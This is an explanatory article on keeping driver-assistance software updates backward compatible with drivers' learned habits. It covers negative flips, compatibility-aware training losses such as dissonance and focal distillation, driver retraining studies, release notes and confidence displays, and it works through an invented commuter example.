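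Averages over broad types of road can also hide such errors. Srivastava and colleagues trained a model to recognise positive and negative film reviews, and mislabelled part of the training data for comedies. At some levels of mislabelling, the new version became more accurate on both positive and negative reviews but less accurate on comedies. Someone who checked only the two main categories would have missed this loss, but could have found it in the list of negative flips, 59.5% of which were comedies at one such level. Engineers could read a list of driving flips in the same way and might notice that many happened in low sun, even if they had not thought to test low sun separately.

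Even a well-chosen collection leaves gaps between the tested scenes. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) tested four openly available autopilots while varying how much room other vehicles left them. In a lane change, the autopilot Apollo waited safely at some settings but failed when it had less room, even though waiting was then more clearly the right choice. With software like this, engineers cannot assume that a new version is safe in a scene just because it passed a harder or easier variant.

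## Can a new model be trained to stay right where the old one was right?

Training can prevent many negative flips, but not all, and it usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Developers either add a penalty for errors in cases the old model got right, or train the new model to produce outputs similar to the old one's. The best of these methods removed nearly two-thirds of the negative flips in tests on image classifiers. There appears to be no published study of a driving system trained this way to match what its drivers have learned.

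### A penalty for new errors

Developers train a classifier by adjusting its internal settings to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Suppose part of the commuter's car judges whether a bright strip on the road is a lane line. Let *y* be 1 if it is a lane line and 0 if it is something else, such as tar, and let *p* be the probability the new model gives to "lane line". Bansal and colleagues start from the usual loss for such yes-or-no questions, the negative log loss, but print it without its minus sign. The correct formula is

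*L* = −[*y* × ln *p* + (1 − *y*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

One of the two terms is always zero, so the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the right answer. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 10%. The old model does not appear in the formula, so ordinary training puts no extra weight on the cases the old model got right.

Bansal and colleagues therefore add a second term, which they call dissonance:

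*D* = 1(*h₁*(*x*) = *y*) × *L*

The first factor is 1 if the old model *h₁* was right about the example and 0 if it was wrong. The total loss is

*L*c = *L* + λ × *D*

where the developer chooses the weight λ. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on compatibility.

Suppose the new model gives the right answer a probability of 30% on an example, and λ is 2. The ordinary loss is 1.20. If the old model also got it wrong, the dissonance is zero and the total stays at 1.20. If the old model got it right, the weighted dissonance adds 2.41, which brings the total to 3.61.

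This matters when an adjustment helps with one example and hurts with another. For instance, it might raise the probability of the right answer from 20% to 60% for worn paint on a wet road, which the old model got wrong, but lower it from 70% to 40% for a strip of tar on a dry road, which the old model got right.

| | Before the adjustment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the wet-road example | 1.61 | 0.51 |
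| Loss on the dry-road example | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary total | 1.97 | 1.43 |
| Total with dissonance (λ = 2) | 2.68 | 3.26 |

Ordinary training makes the adjustment because it lowers the total. With dissonance, the dry-road example counts three times, so the adjustment raises the total and training moves away from it. Any λ above about 0.96 would have this effect here.

Bansal and colleagues describe dissonance as a penalty on new errors, but it also adds a little loss when the new model is right but gives the correct answer a probability below 1. In effect, every example the old model got right has 1 + λ times the normal weight, as Yan and colleagues point out about a loss of the same form. At λ = 2, avoiding one new error reduces the loss about as much as correcting three old ones, so training will leave some correctable old errors in place.

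The penalty also applies only to the training examples. If none of them shows tar shining in low sun, the new model can start to mistake it for a lane line without increasing the loss.

### Should the new model imitate the old one?

Bansal and colleagues also tried two versions in which the new model learns from the old model's probabilities instead of the right answers. If the old model gives the right answer the probability *q₁* and the new one gives it *q₂*, imitation dissonance is

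*D*′ = −[*q₁* × ln *q₂* + (1 − *q₁*) × ln(1 − *q₂*)]

This is smallest when the two probabilities are equal. Strict imitation uses the same formula, but only for examples the old model got right.

Suppose the old model was right about a lane line but gave the right answer a probability of only 55%. If the new model also gives it 55%, the original dissonance is 0.60 and the imitation dissonance is 0.69. If the new model gives it 95%, the original dissonance falls to 0.05, but the imitation dissonance rises to 1.38. So both kinds of imitation penalise the new model for being more confident than the old one in a right answer. Plain imitation also trains the new model to repeat the old model's mistakes. If the old model gave the right answer a probability of only 20%, the penalty is smallest when the new model does the same.

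In all three of Bansal and colleagues' prediction tasks, the original dissonance gave the best combinations of performance and compatibility. They explain that imitation comes from distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger and more accurate one. In their updates, the new model imitated the old one, which was worse because it had learned from only 200 examples. The old model was also poorly calibrated (its stated confidence did not match how often it was right), and the new model learned these misleading probabilities.

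Yan and colleagues found nearly the reverse with much larger image classifiers. Their "naive" method, which has the same form as dissonance, gives extra weight to pictures the old model got right. Their preferred method, focal distillation, works on the raw scores that a network assigns to each category before turning them into probabilities. It penalises the squared difference between the old and new scores on every picture, but six times as heavily where the old model was right. These are their results for three kinds of update, in per cent of test pictures:

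| Update | Training method | New model's errors | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | Ordinary | 30.29 | 6.44 |
| | Extra weight | 29.34 | 5.72 |
| | Focal distillation | 30.47 | 2.35 |
| Larger network | Ordinary | 25.85 | 4.89 |
| | Extra weight | 24.41 | 3.78 |
| | Focal distillation | 26.53 | 2.92 |
| Larger network and more data | Ordinary | 23.81 | 3.56 |
| | Extra weight | 23.30 | 3.12 |
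| | Focal distillation | 27.90 | 2.44 |

Extra weight removed between 11% and 23% of the negative flips in these tests, and the new models made slightly fewer errors overall. On a second collection of pictures, of plants and animals, it raised negative flips from 7.77% to 11.07%. Yan and colleagues say it is hard to find a weight that is strong enough but doesn't make the network memorise its training pictures. Focal distillation reduced negative flips in all these tests, but always with some loss of accuracy.

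They also tried having the new network imitate the old one only where the old one was right, much like strict imitation. With the same network trained again, this left 5.25% negative flips, compared with 3.90% when the new network imitated the old one equally everywhere. Their explanation is that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the pictures before it can reproduce the right answers reliably. Weighting the old network's right answers 21 times as heavily as its wrong ones raised negative flips to 6.94%, more than with no treatment.

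The two teams probably disagree because their old models differed in quality. In the first of Yan and colleagues' updates, the old network was as accurate as the new one and was trained on the same large dataset, so imitating it did little harm. The old network's scores for a thousand categories also contain more information than a right-or-wrong mark. A driver-assistance system developed over years is probably closer to that network than to a model trained on 200 examples.

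### What compatibility costs

Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers with many values of λ and plotted each one's performance against its compatibility score. In the first half of each curve, compatibility rose with little loss of performance, but further gains required larger losses. They conclude that a developer can at least choose a more compatible update without losing much accuracy, even if full compatibility would reduce accuracy too much.

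Yan and colleagues' work suggests why a model can gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy. Many versions of a model have about the same error rate but make different errors, so training can choose one whose errors overlap more with the old model's. Once no such version is left to choose, further compatibility requires giving up some corrections of the old model's errors. Accuracy and compatibility conflict when a model of limited size, trained on limited data, cannot get every case right. A model that was always right would have no negative flips, as *MUSCLE* notes.

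Preventing negative flips can add many errors overall when the new model is much better than the old one. In the last update in the table, focal distillation prevented 112 negative flips per 10,000 pictures, but the new network made 409 more errors in total than an ordinarily trained one. This lost about a third of the improvement that the larger network and extra data would have brought.

This trade-off could still benefit a driver. Suppose compatible training leaves the commuter's car in the invented example with 300 errors instead of 200, 10 on dry roads and 290 on wet ones. With her old habits, she would miss 21.5 of them, compared with 49 after the more accurate but incompatible update.

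The compatible version is better only while the driver keeps her old habits. If she later catches 95% of errors in every kind of situation, she would miss 15 per 10,000 situations with the compatible version and 10 with the other. The compatible version would then be making 100 errors per 10,000 situations that the other version would avoid, and she would no longer be using the mental model it was designed to match.

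Drivers who never used the old version never benefit from compatibility. A newcomer who catches 56% of errors on every road misses 132 with the compatible version and 88 with the more accurate one. If all drivers were either newcomers like this or people with the old habits, the compatible version would reduce uncaught errors overall only if people with the old habits did more than about 62% of the driving. Their share of the driving falls as new owners arrive and experienced ones adapt, so the best value of λ for one release may be too high for a later one.

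### When the new system has more to recognise

Focal distillation helps much less when an update adds categories. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of categories, the method reduced negative flips only from 8.05% to 7.37%. For example, if an update added a category for electric scooter riders, the new version might mistake some cyclists for scooter riders even though the old version had identified them correctly.

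Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, attribute the problem to the margin, the gap between the score of the right category and the highest score among the others. The margin shrinks as categories are added, until a small change in the network can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Their method adds a fixed bonus to the new categories' scores during training, so an old category such as "cyclist" has to outscore a new one such as "scooter rider" by a wider margin. They remove the bonus after training, but the model keeps the wider margin.

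A large bonus alone would make the network poor at recognising the new categories, so Ricci and colleagues train it to imitate two others, the old network and a new one trained in the ordinary way on all the categories. On a standard collection of photographs, negative flips fell from 9.15% to 6.09%, while the overall error rate barely changed (32.88% and 32.76%). On a smaller collection, flips fell from 14.04% to 9.26%. A developer has to train an additional network, but the finished product has to run only one.

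Ensembles reduce flips further but need far more computing power. An ensemble averages the scores of several separately trained networks, so any one network's quirks matter less. When the old and new versions were both ensembles of 16 networks, Yan and colleagues found only 1.70% negative flips, and the error rate fell to 25.98%. But this system has about 16 times as many internal settings as a single network. Yan and colleagues consider ensembles impractical for large-scale use, and a car also has to process its camera images immediately on the computer it was built with.

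Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, instead blend the old and new models' internal settings into a single model. They report fewer negative flips with no loss of the new model's accuracy and no extra computation when the model runs. The method is meant for updates that add training data. It needs two models with the same structure, so it would not work if the manufacturer replaced the network with a larger one.

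Another option is to keep the old model running alongside the new one and choose between their answers case by case. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions this approach but instead has the system either give its answer or withhold it. It sets the threshold for withholding so that few previously correct answers are lost. In a car, the nearest equivalent to withholding an answer is asking the driver to take over, which helps only if the driver has time to respond.

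All these methods protect right answers on ordinary test cases, but an update can also make a model easier to mislead with deliberately altered inputs. Focal distillation was not designed to prevent this, according to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024).

### Keeping the old mistakes

*MUSCLE* applies imitation to language models. Companies often adapt a general language model to a particular task by training a small add-on called an adapter, which they have to retrain whenever the general model changes. *MUSCLE* starts from the new model's adapter and trains it further. For each word or part of a word, the adapter learns from the new model if its own prediction is already correct, and from the old model if it isn't.

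When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 on a multiple-choice test of everyday understanding, this method cut negative flips from 10.27% to 6.10%. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% with ordinary training to 79.5%, perhaps because the final model combined what the two earlier ones had learned. So making a model compatible doesn't always make it less accurate. But ordinary training had made Llama 2 only 0.2 points more accurate than Llama 1 on this test, which left plenty of room for a better method.

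The results were worse when the old model was weak. On school mathematics, the small model Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of problems, and its successor solved 30.0% with ordinary training. With *MUSCLE*, the successor solved 27.0%, and negative flips hardly changed. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues' results, since imitating a poor model passes on its errors and protects very few right answers.

*MUSCLE* also argues that when neither version can get a case right, the new one should at least fail in the same way, because users may have learned to cope with the old failure. Suppose the commuter's car always drifts to the right on worn paint, and she has learned to hold the wheel slightly to the left there. An update that made it drift to the left instead would cause no negative flip, but her habit would now make the drift worse. Dissonance doesn't penalize such changes because it is zero wherever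 the old model was wrong. Training the new model simply to imitate the old one would discourage them.

### Which drivers, and which earlier version?

Bansal and colleagues' dissonance protects all of the old model's right answers equally, whoever relies on them. Martinez and colleagues give extra weight to cases from one user's own history with the system. In their main experiment, they treated each student as a user of a model that predicted whether students would answer a question correctly. For each student, they tried nine combinations of weights, including one without personalisation, and kept the combination that did best on a separate part of that student's data.

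The reported improvement in the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility averaged around 20%, but it varied widely. Of the ten students in one dataset, one gained 307%, two gained less than 10%, and three ended up slightly worse off than without personalisation. Students whose history differed most from everyone else's tended to gain most. The gains were smaller for groups of people defined by a shared characteristic, such as family relationship.

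For a car, this would mean training and testing a separate version for each driver or group of drivers. It would also guard best against new errors on the roads a driver uses most, which are not always the ones where she most needs that protection. If the commuter drives on mountain roads once a year, they make up very little of her driving history. But she may trust the car there because it has done well on her commute. Martinez and colleagues say their method works only if a user's future cases resemble the past ones.

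Drivers of the same car model may also have learned different versions of its software. The loss compares the new model with only one predecessor, usually the latest, but some owners may have skipped a release or still have habits from an earlier one. In the invented example, the old version and the incompatible update share 150 errors. A third version fully compatible with both could make errors only in those 150 situations, so it would have to be at least 98.5% accurate, compared with 96% and 98% for its predecessors. Each further version that drivers have learned can add to the situations in which the next one has to be right.

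Comparing each release only with the one before it also lets small incompatibilities add up. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues measured this in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021), using stored labels for 25,000 photographs. They updated the labels 16 times, moving from older to newer through 17 image classifiers. When they always used the newest model's labels, 79.2% were right at the end, but labels had changed from right to wrong 24,214 times along the way. These negative flips accumulated at a roughly steady rate.

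Träuble and colleagues then used a more cautious rule. After each new model, they combined the predictions of all the models so far, giving more weight to the more reliable ones, to estimate how likely each label was to be right. They changed a stored label only if the new one was at least ten times as likely as the old one. This reduced the negative flips to 2,112 but lowered final accuracy by 2.2 percentage points to 77.0%. In a test where successive models differed little in accuracy, the cautious rules gave more accurate labels than always using the newest model's predictions.

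Träuble and colleagues mention over-the-air updates to car autopilots as a reason to care about compatibility, but their rule would be hard to use in a moving car. A system can gather evidence about a photograph in a collection for years because the photograph stays the same, whereas a car sees each scene for the first time and would have to run several models at once to compare their answers.

Their count of flips still matters to car makers. Suppose each of 12 monthly releases causes 50 negative flips in 10,000 situations, so each release scores about 0.995 against the one before. That makes 600 flips in a year, even if later releases repair many of them. A developer who also compared each release with the version from a year earlier would see how far the system had moved from what long-time owners learned.

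After a complete redesign, the old model's outputs may not be comparable enough for the new one to imitate. Matching the old model's scores requires both versions to use the same categories, and *MUSCLE* does not cover new models that split text into different units. Bansal and colleagues' dissonance needs only a record of whether the old model was right. A manufacturer that replaced radar with cameras could still use dissonance if it had recordings that both versions could process. Without them, it could not tell which of the new system's errors were new.

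### What exists for driving

Current research on updating driving software deals with related problems, such as compatibility between parts of the software. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* compares three ways to keep a car driving well after an update to its perception model. Engineers can retrain everything downstream, fine-tune it from the earlier version, or add a lightweight conversion between the new perception model and the old driving policy. The car could drive well after such an update and still fail in places where its driver has stopped watching.

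*ContinualDrive* (2026) provides a benchmark for repeated updates of driving planners that learn from data. It could make training methods easier to compare, but measuring compatibility with drivers would also require data on where drivers trust the car.

*Improving While Deployed* (2026) comes closest to a practical update process. It uses recordings of driver takeovers to work out what the car should have done beforehand, then trains an end-to-end driving model to act earlier. In difficult simulated scenes, the updated model did substantially better than the one already in use, and a manufacturer could deliver it over the air.

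However, training on takeovers alone could create the problem Bansal and colleagues describe. The commuter corrects the car almost only on wet roads, so nearly all the training examples would come from wet roads. The new model would improve there but would have almost nothing in its training to keep it right on dry roads. To fill this gap, the developer could check a sample of the many uneventful drives and add a dissonance term for scenes the old version had handled well.

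No one has directly shown that compatible training helps people. In Bansal and colleagues' web game, people worked with an update that followed a hand-written rule and was fully compatible. The models the team trained with dissonance were only partly compatible, and no people worked with them. So it is unclear how much a driver would gain if training raised the compatibility score from, say, 0.98 to 0.99.

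The project by Bansal and colleagues released its loss functions in an open-source library, Backward Compatibility ML, which developers can use to try the method. The library also includes charts for comparing two models. For a car maker, deciding which paths count as right answers is harder than implementing the method.

### Protecting only the situations that matter most

Much of the cost arises because dissonance protects every right answer, including those that no driver relies on. A developer could reserve the penalty for situations that are dangerous and in which drivers trust the car. In the formula, this takes one more factor:

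*L*c = *L* + λ × *w*(*x*) × *D*

Here *w*(*x*) is large where an uncaught error would be likely and harmful, and zero where drivers are already watching. This illustration is modeled on Bansal and colleagues' local compatibility and Martinez and colleagues' weights, but neither team tested it on driving.

In the invented example, the developer could set *w* to 1 on dry roads and 0 on wet ones. Training would then protect only the 5,990 dry-road situations among the 9,600 that the old version handled correctly. On wet roads, the new version would be free to replace old errors with new ones. If it made 10 errors on dry roads and 190 on wet ones, the commuter would miss 16.5 of those errors, the same number as with a fully compatible update of equal accuracy.

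This should reduce accuracy less, because training is freer to correct errors where the old version was worst. Drivers tend to trust a system where it has worked well, so the situations this approach protects also contain fewer old errors to correct. The commuter's car made only ten on dry roads. Newcomers would lose less too, since the new version would keep fewer avoidable errors.

But the manufacturer would have to know where drivers trust the car, which differs from driver to driver. The commuter's neighbour, who relies on his car in the rain, would get no protection there. If the developer adds wet roads for him, then night driving and roadworks for other owners, the list will eventually cover nearly everything the old version got right, and most of the savings will disappear. Trust also changes after the update. Once the car has driven well in the rain for a year, the commuter may start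 looking at the navigation screen on wet roads too, and the next release would have to protect those as well.

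## Can drivers be retrained after an update?

Present evidence suggests that drivers can be retrained only in part. A short course reliably improves what drivers know about a driver-assistance system, at least on the same day. But in the most detailed recent experiments, no kind of training led to clearly better decisions at the wheel than any other. Retraining after an update also requires someone to work out what has changed, explain it to everyone who drives the car, and repeat this for each release.

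Bansal and colleagues consider retraining users as an alternative to compatible updates and raise three objections. Updates may come too often. A single update may change too many things. And the change may be impossible to explain to a driver, since a self-driving car's new errors may depend on features of its sensor data that mean nothing to a person. These objections leave open whether a rare, short and clear lesson would make people supervise the car better.

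### Knowing more without deciding better

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance*, trained and tested 120 people for the AAA Foundation. The training covered adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 system, and a simpler form of lane keeping that steers only when the car drifts towards a line.

In the first experiment, three groups of 20 people watched a video about what each function does, how to switch it on and off, and where it is unreliable. One group's video also warned about overtrust and distraction. Another group saw the right answers to a knowledge test before the video and discussed their mistakes with the experimenter.

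The feedback group improved most. Its score on cruise control rose by 29 points, compared with 12 for the basic video and 11 for the video with warnings. However, the tests before and after the video used the same questions, and only the feedback group had seen the answers, so some of its gain may come from remembering them. This group also started lowest on cruise control, at 62%, so it had more room to improve.

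Everyone then drove nine short scenes in a simulator and had to switch a function off when they thought it had reached a limit. The three groups made the right decision about equally often, in 68% to 72% of cases. Accuracy varied much more between scenes than between groups. Drivers made the right decision 98% of the time in heavy traffic, but only 48% of the time where the lane lines had faded and 43% in a dark tunnel. Some drivers were also too cautious. In a gentle motorway curve that the Level 2 system could handle, only 58% of decisions were right.

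For the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues recruited another 60 people and divided them into four groups of 15. Two groups learned from a video and two in a Hyundai on a test track. Some people only watched a demonstration, while others practised, either by answering questions during the video or by driving the car themselves. The table averages their knowledge scores over the three functions and gives the share of correct decisions in the simulator, all in per cent:

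| Training | Knowledge before | Knowledge after | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, demonstration | 71 | 85 | 71 |
| Video, practice questions | 76 | 89 | 70 |
| In the car, demonstration | 79 | 93 | 67 |
| In the car, driving | 74 | 89 | 68 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people learned more in the car than from the video. However, all four groups had raw gains of about 14 points, and the difference appears only after adjusting for prior knowledge, age, education and driving experience. Some adjustment is reasonable, because people who start with a high score have less left to learn, but a carmaker would want stronger evidence before training its customers on a test track.

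The groups trained in the car made no better decisions than the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training in the car may still help in scenes like those people practised, such as a sharp curve with cruise control and a construction zone. Their counts hardly support this. In that curve, 18 of the 30 people trained in the car decided correctly, against 19 of the 30 who had watched a video. In the construction zone, the counts were 18 and 17. The only visible gap was in a sharp curve with the Level 2 system, where 29 people trained in the car decided correctly, against 23 who had watched a video.

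The 60 newly trained drivers also had 28 collisions in 540 scenes. Twelve happened in the sharp curve with cruise control on, where drivers apparently failed to expect the curve or to realise that the car would not slow down for it.

These results don't prove that training is useless. Every group received some training, so the experiments can't show how untrained drivers would have done. With only 15 or 20 people in each group, a modest benefit could also have gone undetected. The scoring of decisions was also strict. In the first experiment the functions never failed, even in fog or on faded lines, and a few participants said afterwards that they had left a function on because it seemed to be working. A driver who left lane keeping on but held the wheel firmly would have been marked wrong, although she might have been safe on a real road.

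The participants' explanation still matters for updates. A driver may hear that the new version is less reliable in low sun, then drive through low sun ten times without trouble. If the car makes a mistake in only one of fifty such drives, her own experience will contradict what she was correctly told for weeks.

### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

A manufacturer could avoid most of Bansal and colleagues' objections by teaching drivers that they have to watch the road whatever the car can do, since no update changes that. In *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (2022), DeGuzman and Donmez compared this approach with teaching a system's limits. According to Zhang and colleagues, teaching drivers their responsibilities was as effective as teaching them the limits, both for their knowledge and for their intentions to rely on the system appropriately. But DeGuzman and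 Donmez used videos and did not measure how people drove.

Zhang and colleagues' group with the extra warnings provides a partial test at the wheel. These drivers kept a steadier position in the lane, which may mean they were more careful. Their position varied by 1.17 feet (about 36 cm), against 1.46 feet for the feedback group and 1.38 feet for the basic-video group, though the difference from the basic-video group was not statistically significant. They were no better at deciding when to switch a function off, and they were less satisfied with the systems than the basic-video group.

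General reminders to supervise also failed to prevent crashes in the test-track experiments of *Automation Expectation Mismatch*.

In the invented example, the commuter catches 30% of the car's errors on dry roads after the incompatible update and misses 49 errors in all. For a general lesson about responsibility to bring her back to the 26.5 she missed before the update, she would have to catch 67.5% on dry roads, and keep that up through thousands of situations in which nothing goes wrong. That lesson would require her to pay more attention everywhere, whereas a lesson about the new errors could require it in only a few places.

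Teaching a routine may be a useful compromise. The National Academies describe one called CHAT ("check, assess and takeover"), which researchers developed for more automated cars to improve drivers' awareness of the road before they take back control. In a similar routine for the first drives after an update, the driver could keep her hands on the wheel and treat familiar roads as unfamiliar. This would work for any release, but she would probably need to know that the update could have changed how the car drives. Otherwise, she would have no reason to keep following the routine after the third or fourth uneventful update.

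### Who gets taught, and when

Frequent updates are less of an obstacle to retraining if each lesson covers only what changed, since a driver who already knows the system needs to learn only the differences. With 12 releases a year, a five-minute lesson for each would take an hour a year. A session in Zhang and colleagues' second experiment took about 80 minutes with the video. Repeating it for every release would take each driver 16 hours a year, which few would accept.

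It is much less clear whether so short a lesson would work. For their 2025 report, the National Academies' researchers reviewed 44 studies of driver-assistance training. They could not determine from the studies when to train drivers, how long the training should last or how often to repeat it. Only four studies tested people both before and after training. There is also no validated test of a driver's mental model, so a manufacturer that wrote a lesson about an update would have no agreed way to check whether drivers had understood it.

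The studies also left out the drivers who may need the most help. Nearly all samples consisted of licensed drivers between 25 and 55. Nobody had tested training for novices, professional drivers or people who drive a lot for their work, such as police officers. Nineteen of the studies included a more automated type of system, which lets the driver stop supervising under certain conditions and was not on sale in the United States.

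Outside the laboratory, training mostly depends on what owners come across. The National Academies' researchers telephoned car dealerships and interviewed ten salespeople, nine of whom had received training on driver-assistance systems, mostly through online modules from the manufacturer. A well-informed salesperson can help on the day of the sale, but an over-the-air update may arrive two years later, when the buyer has no reason to visit a dealership. Someone who borrows the car may never have spoken to a salesperson.

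The researchers also collected 44 teaching materials from manufacturers, insurers, safety groups and others. Nine had no identifiable date, and a few web pages with recently revised text still contained videos five to eleven years old. An owner can't rely on an old video to learn how her car handles faded lines now, because it may describe software the car no longer runs, though it may still be good enough to explain what cruise control is. Of the 39 sources that were not themselves owner's manuals, 16 referred people to the manual, which leads back to the manufacturer.

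Drivers can teach themselves by trying the new version, but the Iowa simulator studies found that trying a new function can make people more confident without improving their understanding.

### Release notes as a substitute for a lesson

Release notes cost almost nothing to send and reach the car at the right moment. But the person who dismisses them from the touchscreen may be the only one who sees them, and other members of the household will also drive the updated car. It is unclear what share of drivers read them. Most of the early Tesla owners in Dikmen's survey checked several sources of information after an update, but they were enthusiasts.

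Reading release notes may not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with owner's manuals, which, like release notes, people read on their own. In one, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019) found that information based on manuals did not help people decide when to take over from a partly automated car. Singer and Jenness (2020) found that people used a system better after instruction in the car than after reading a manual or watching a video. According to Koustanaï and colleagues (2012), drivers who trained in a simulator with a collision warning system understood it better and behaved more safely than drivers who had only a manual. Release notes are much shorter than manuals, which may help, but they also have to correct beliefs that drivers have formed from experience.

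Suppose, generously, that an ideal note gets every reader of the commuter's type to catch 95% of errors everywhere. Readers would miss 10 errors per 10,000 situations, while everyone else would still miss 49. To bring the average back down to its pre-update level of 26.5, about 58% of drivers would have to read the note, believe it and act on it every time.

Real release notes are usually less helpful than that. A driver can't learn where to look or when to hold the wheel from a line about upgraded neural network training, like the one in Tesla's notes for the version Electrek's editor was driving.

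A note that reports only improvements could even do harm. "Better lane keeping in the rain" would accurately describe the incompatible update in the example, but it could lead the commuter to relax on wet roads, which would be worse for her than keeping her outdated habits. For the note to be useful, the company would have to tell drivers that the car still fails more often in the rain than on dry roads, and that it now makes some mistakes on dry roads that it did not make before, and few companies would be keen to do that.

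The format could be better too. The National Academies' researchers say that asking people questions is one of the best ways to make them remember what they have learned. Instead of a page to scroll through, the car could show a short clip and ask the driver whether the new version will hold the lane there, then tell her the answer. The large gains of Zhang and colleagues' feedback group give this idea only some support, because no one in that study had to remember anything beyond the same visit.

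### Putting the difference between two versions into words

A good lesson describes the new errors accurately and briefly. Engineers can look for such a description by fitting a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to the differences between the two versions.

Engineers first mark every negative flip in a set of test scenes and describe each scene in terms a driver could use, such as weather, light, road type and the condition of the painted lines. A program then finds the question that best separates the flips from all other scenes, splits the scenes by the answer, and repeats the search within each group. If engineers stop the program after two or three questions, they can describe the group with the most flips in one sentence, using the answers that led to it.

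In the invented example, the update adds 50 errors in 6,000 dry-road situations. Suppose the program first picks out the 600 situations in which the sun is low, which contain 40 of the new errors. From those, it then picks out the 100 in which a strip of tar runs beside the lane line, which contain 35. The lesson would then be: "In low sun, the car may mistake a strip of tar for the lane line."

If this sentence led the commuter to catch 95% of the errors in those 100 situations, and she drove as before everywhere else, the number of errors she missed would fall from 49 to about 26, nearly the same as before the update. She would have to be more careful in only one dry-road situation out of 60, and the other 15 new errors could remain unexplained.

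The method works this well only because I made the new errors follow a simple pattern. An update can instead scatter errors over many kinds of scene, and then no short rule covers more than a few. Bansal and colleagues raise this objection when they say that an update may change too many things at once. Engineers can let the program use more questions, but people find longer descriptions harder to use, as players in the factory game did with two-part rules. After a full course, people in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment still got between a fifth and a quarter of the questions about the Level 2 system wrong.

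The sensor objection is that the best predictor of the new errors may be a pattern of contrast in the camera image, which drivers have no word for. Engineers can restrict the program to questions about weather, light and other things a driver can see, but this makes the rule less accurate. It may flag 1,000 situations instead of 100 to catch the same 35 errors. The driver will see the car behave well in nearly all of them, so she may stop believing the warning.

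Stating a rule clearly also doesn't guarantee that drivers will act on it. Lane keeping assistance has to detect the lines on both sides, which is easy to understand. Yet when a vehicle ahead blocked a line in Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, only 10 of the 60 newly trained drivers responded correctly. Drivers must recognise the situation as it happens, so a rule about low sun and tar would be useful mainly because drivers can easily see both.

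### Why retraining works better for pilots

Pilots face a similar problem when their airline buys a new variant of an aircraft they already fly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the two versions compared and grades the training pilots need from Level A to Level E. At Level A, pilots can study the differences on their own, for instance by reading a bulletin. Level B requires guided instruction, such as a computer course. Level C requires practice on a device that reproduces the aircraft's systems, and Level D requires a device that also lets pilots practise manoeuvres. Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

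On this scale, release notes would be a form of Level A training, but with no check that the driver has read them. A video course like Zhang and colleagues' would be closer to Level B, and a session on a test track closer to Level E. The grading would suit cars quite well, because a new menu needs only a note, while an update that shifts the system's errors to roads where drivers have stopped watching might call for practice.

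The system works because the airline knows which pilots fly which aircraft, pays them for their training hours and records who has completed the training. A pilot who hasn't done the required course is not allowed to fly the variant. An ordinary driving licence, by contrast, covers the car before and after the update, and nobody checks whether the driver knows what changed. The manufacturer may have the owner's email address, but it doesn't know who else drives the car.

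A carmaker could imitate one part of this arrangement. Since driver assistance is optional, the car could keep the updated function off until the driver has completed a short lesson. Drivers with their own profiles would each have to complete it once. Some would click through without reading, and others might leave the function off permanently, which would be a loss if it made them safer. Someone would still have to check the lesson's content.

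Even professional training fails if it leaves out the important difference. Pilots of the earlier Boeing 737 could move to the 737 MAX after a short computer-based course that did not mention MCAS, a software function that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the FAA required pilots to train on MCAS in a simulator before they flew the aircraft again. Boeing's engineers knew about MCAS because they had designed it, but a team that retrains a camera model may not know that its car now follows strips of tar, in which case it cannot warn drivers.

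### Making the lesson shorter

In their workshop paper, Bansal and colleagues treat retraining and compatibility as remedies that can be combined. They suggest that a developer might release an update that is only partly compatible if good explanations help users understand what has changed. A more compatible update would also reduce the effort of retraining.

After a fully compatible update, the commuter doesn't need to learn anything new to stay safe. An update that adds only ten errors on dry roads is almost fully compatible. If the car still made 200 errors in total, 20 on dry roads and 180 on wet ones, she would miss 23 of them with her old habits. That is fewer than she missed before the update, even if she were given no note, video or quiz.

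However, a smaller number of new errors can be harder to explain. One sentence can describe 50 errors that all involve low sun and tar, while 10 unrelated errors might need 10 sentences. Training for compatibility could well remove the errors with an obvious pattern and leave the unrelated ones. The driver in the example would still be better off, because she would miss only 7 of 10 unrelated errors, compared with 35 of 50 if nobody warned her.

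When two candidate updates are about equally accurate and compatible, a developer could choose the one whose new errors are easier to describe. Engineers would have to write the driver's lesson before choosing which version to release, while they can still reject an update they can't explain.

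## Does it help if the car shows how confident it is?

Showing the car's confidence can help, at least in simulators. In one experiment, drivers who saw a signal of rising uncertainty before the car failed avoided a stopped vehicle with more time to spare. But the experimenters set that signal themselves, and a real car would have to compute it with software that can report high confidence when it is wrong. An update can also change what a displayed number means, so the driver has to relearn how to read it.

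Bansal and colleagues name shared confidence as a third remedy, besides compatible updates and retraining. Without it, a driver has to remember where the system fails. If the car shows how confident it is in each situation, she can respond to the display instead, and an update that moves the error boundary should matter less to her.

### What a display could do for the commuter

Suppose the commuter's car shows a yellow light when its confidence is low. The light comes on for three quarters of the car's errors, on dry and wet roads alike, with both the old software and the incompatible update. As before, she catches 95% of errors when she is watching closely and 30% when she is not. Her uncaught errors per 10,000 situations then depend on what she goes by:

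| She watches closely | Old version | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| On wet roads | 26.5 | 49 |
| When the light is on | 85 | 42.5 |
| In both cases | 21.6 | 19.8 |

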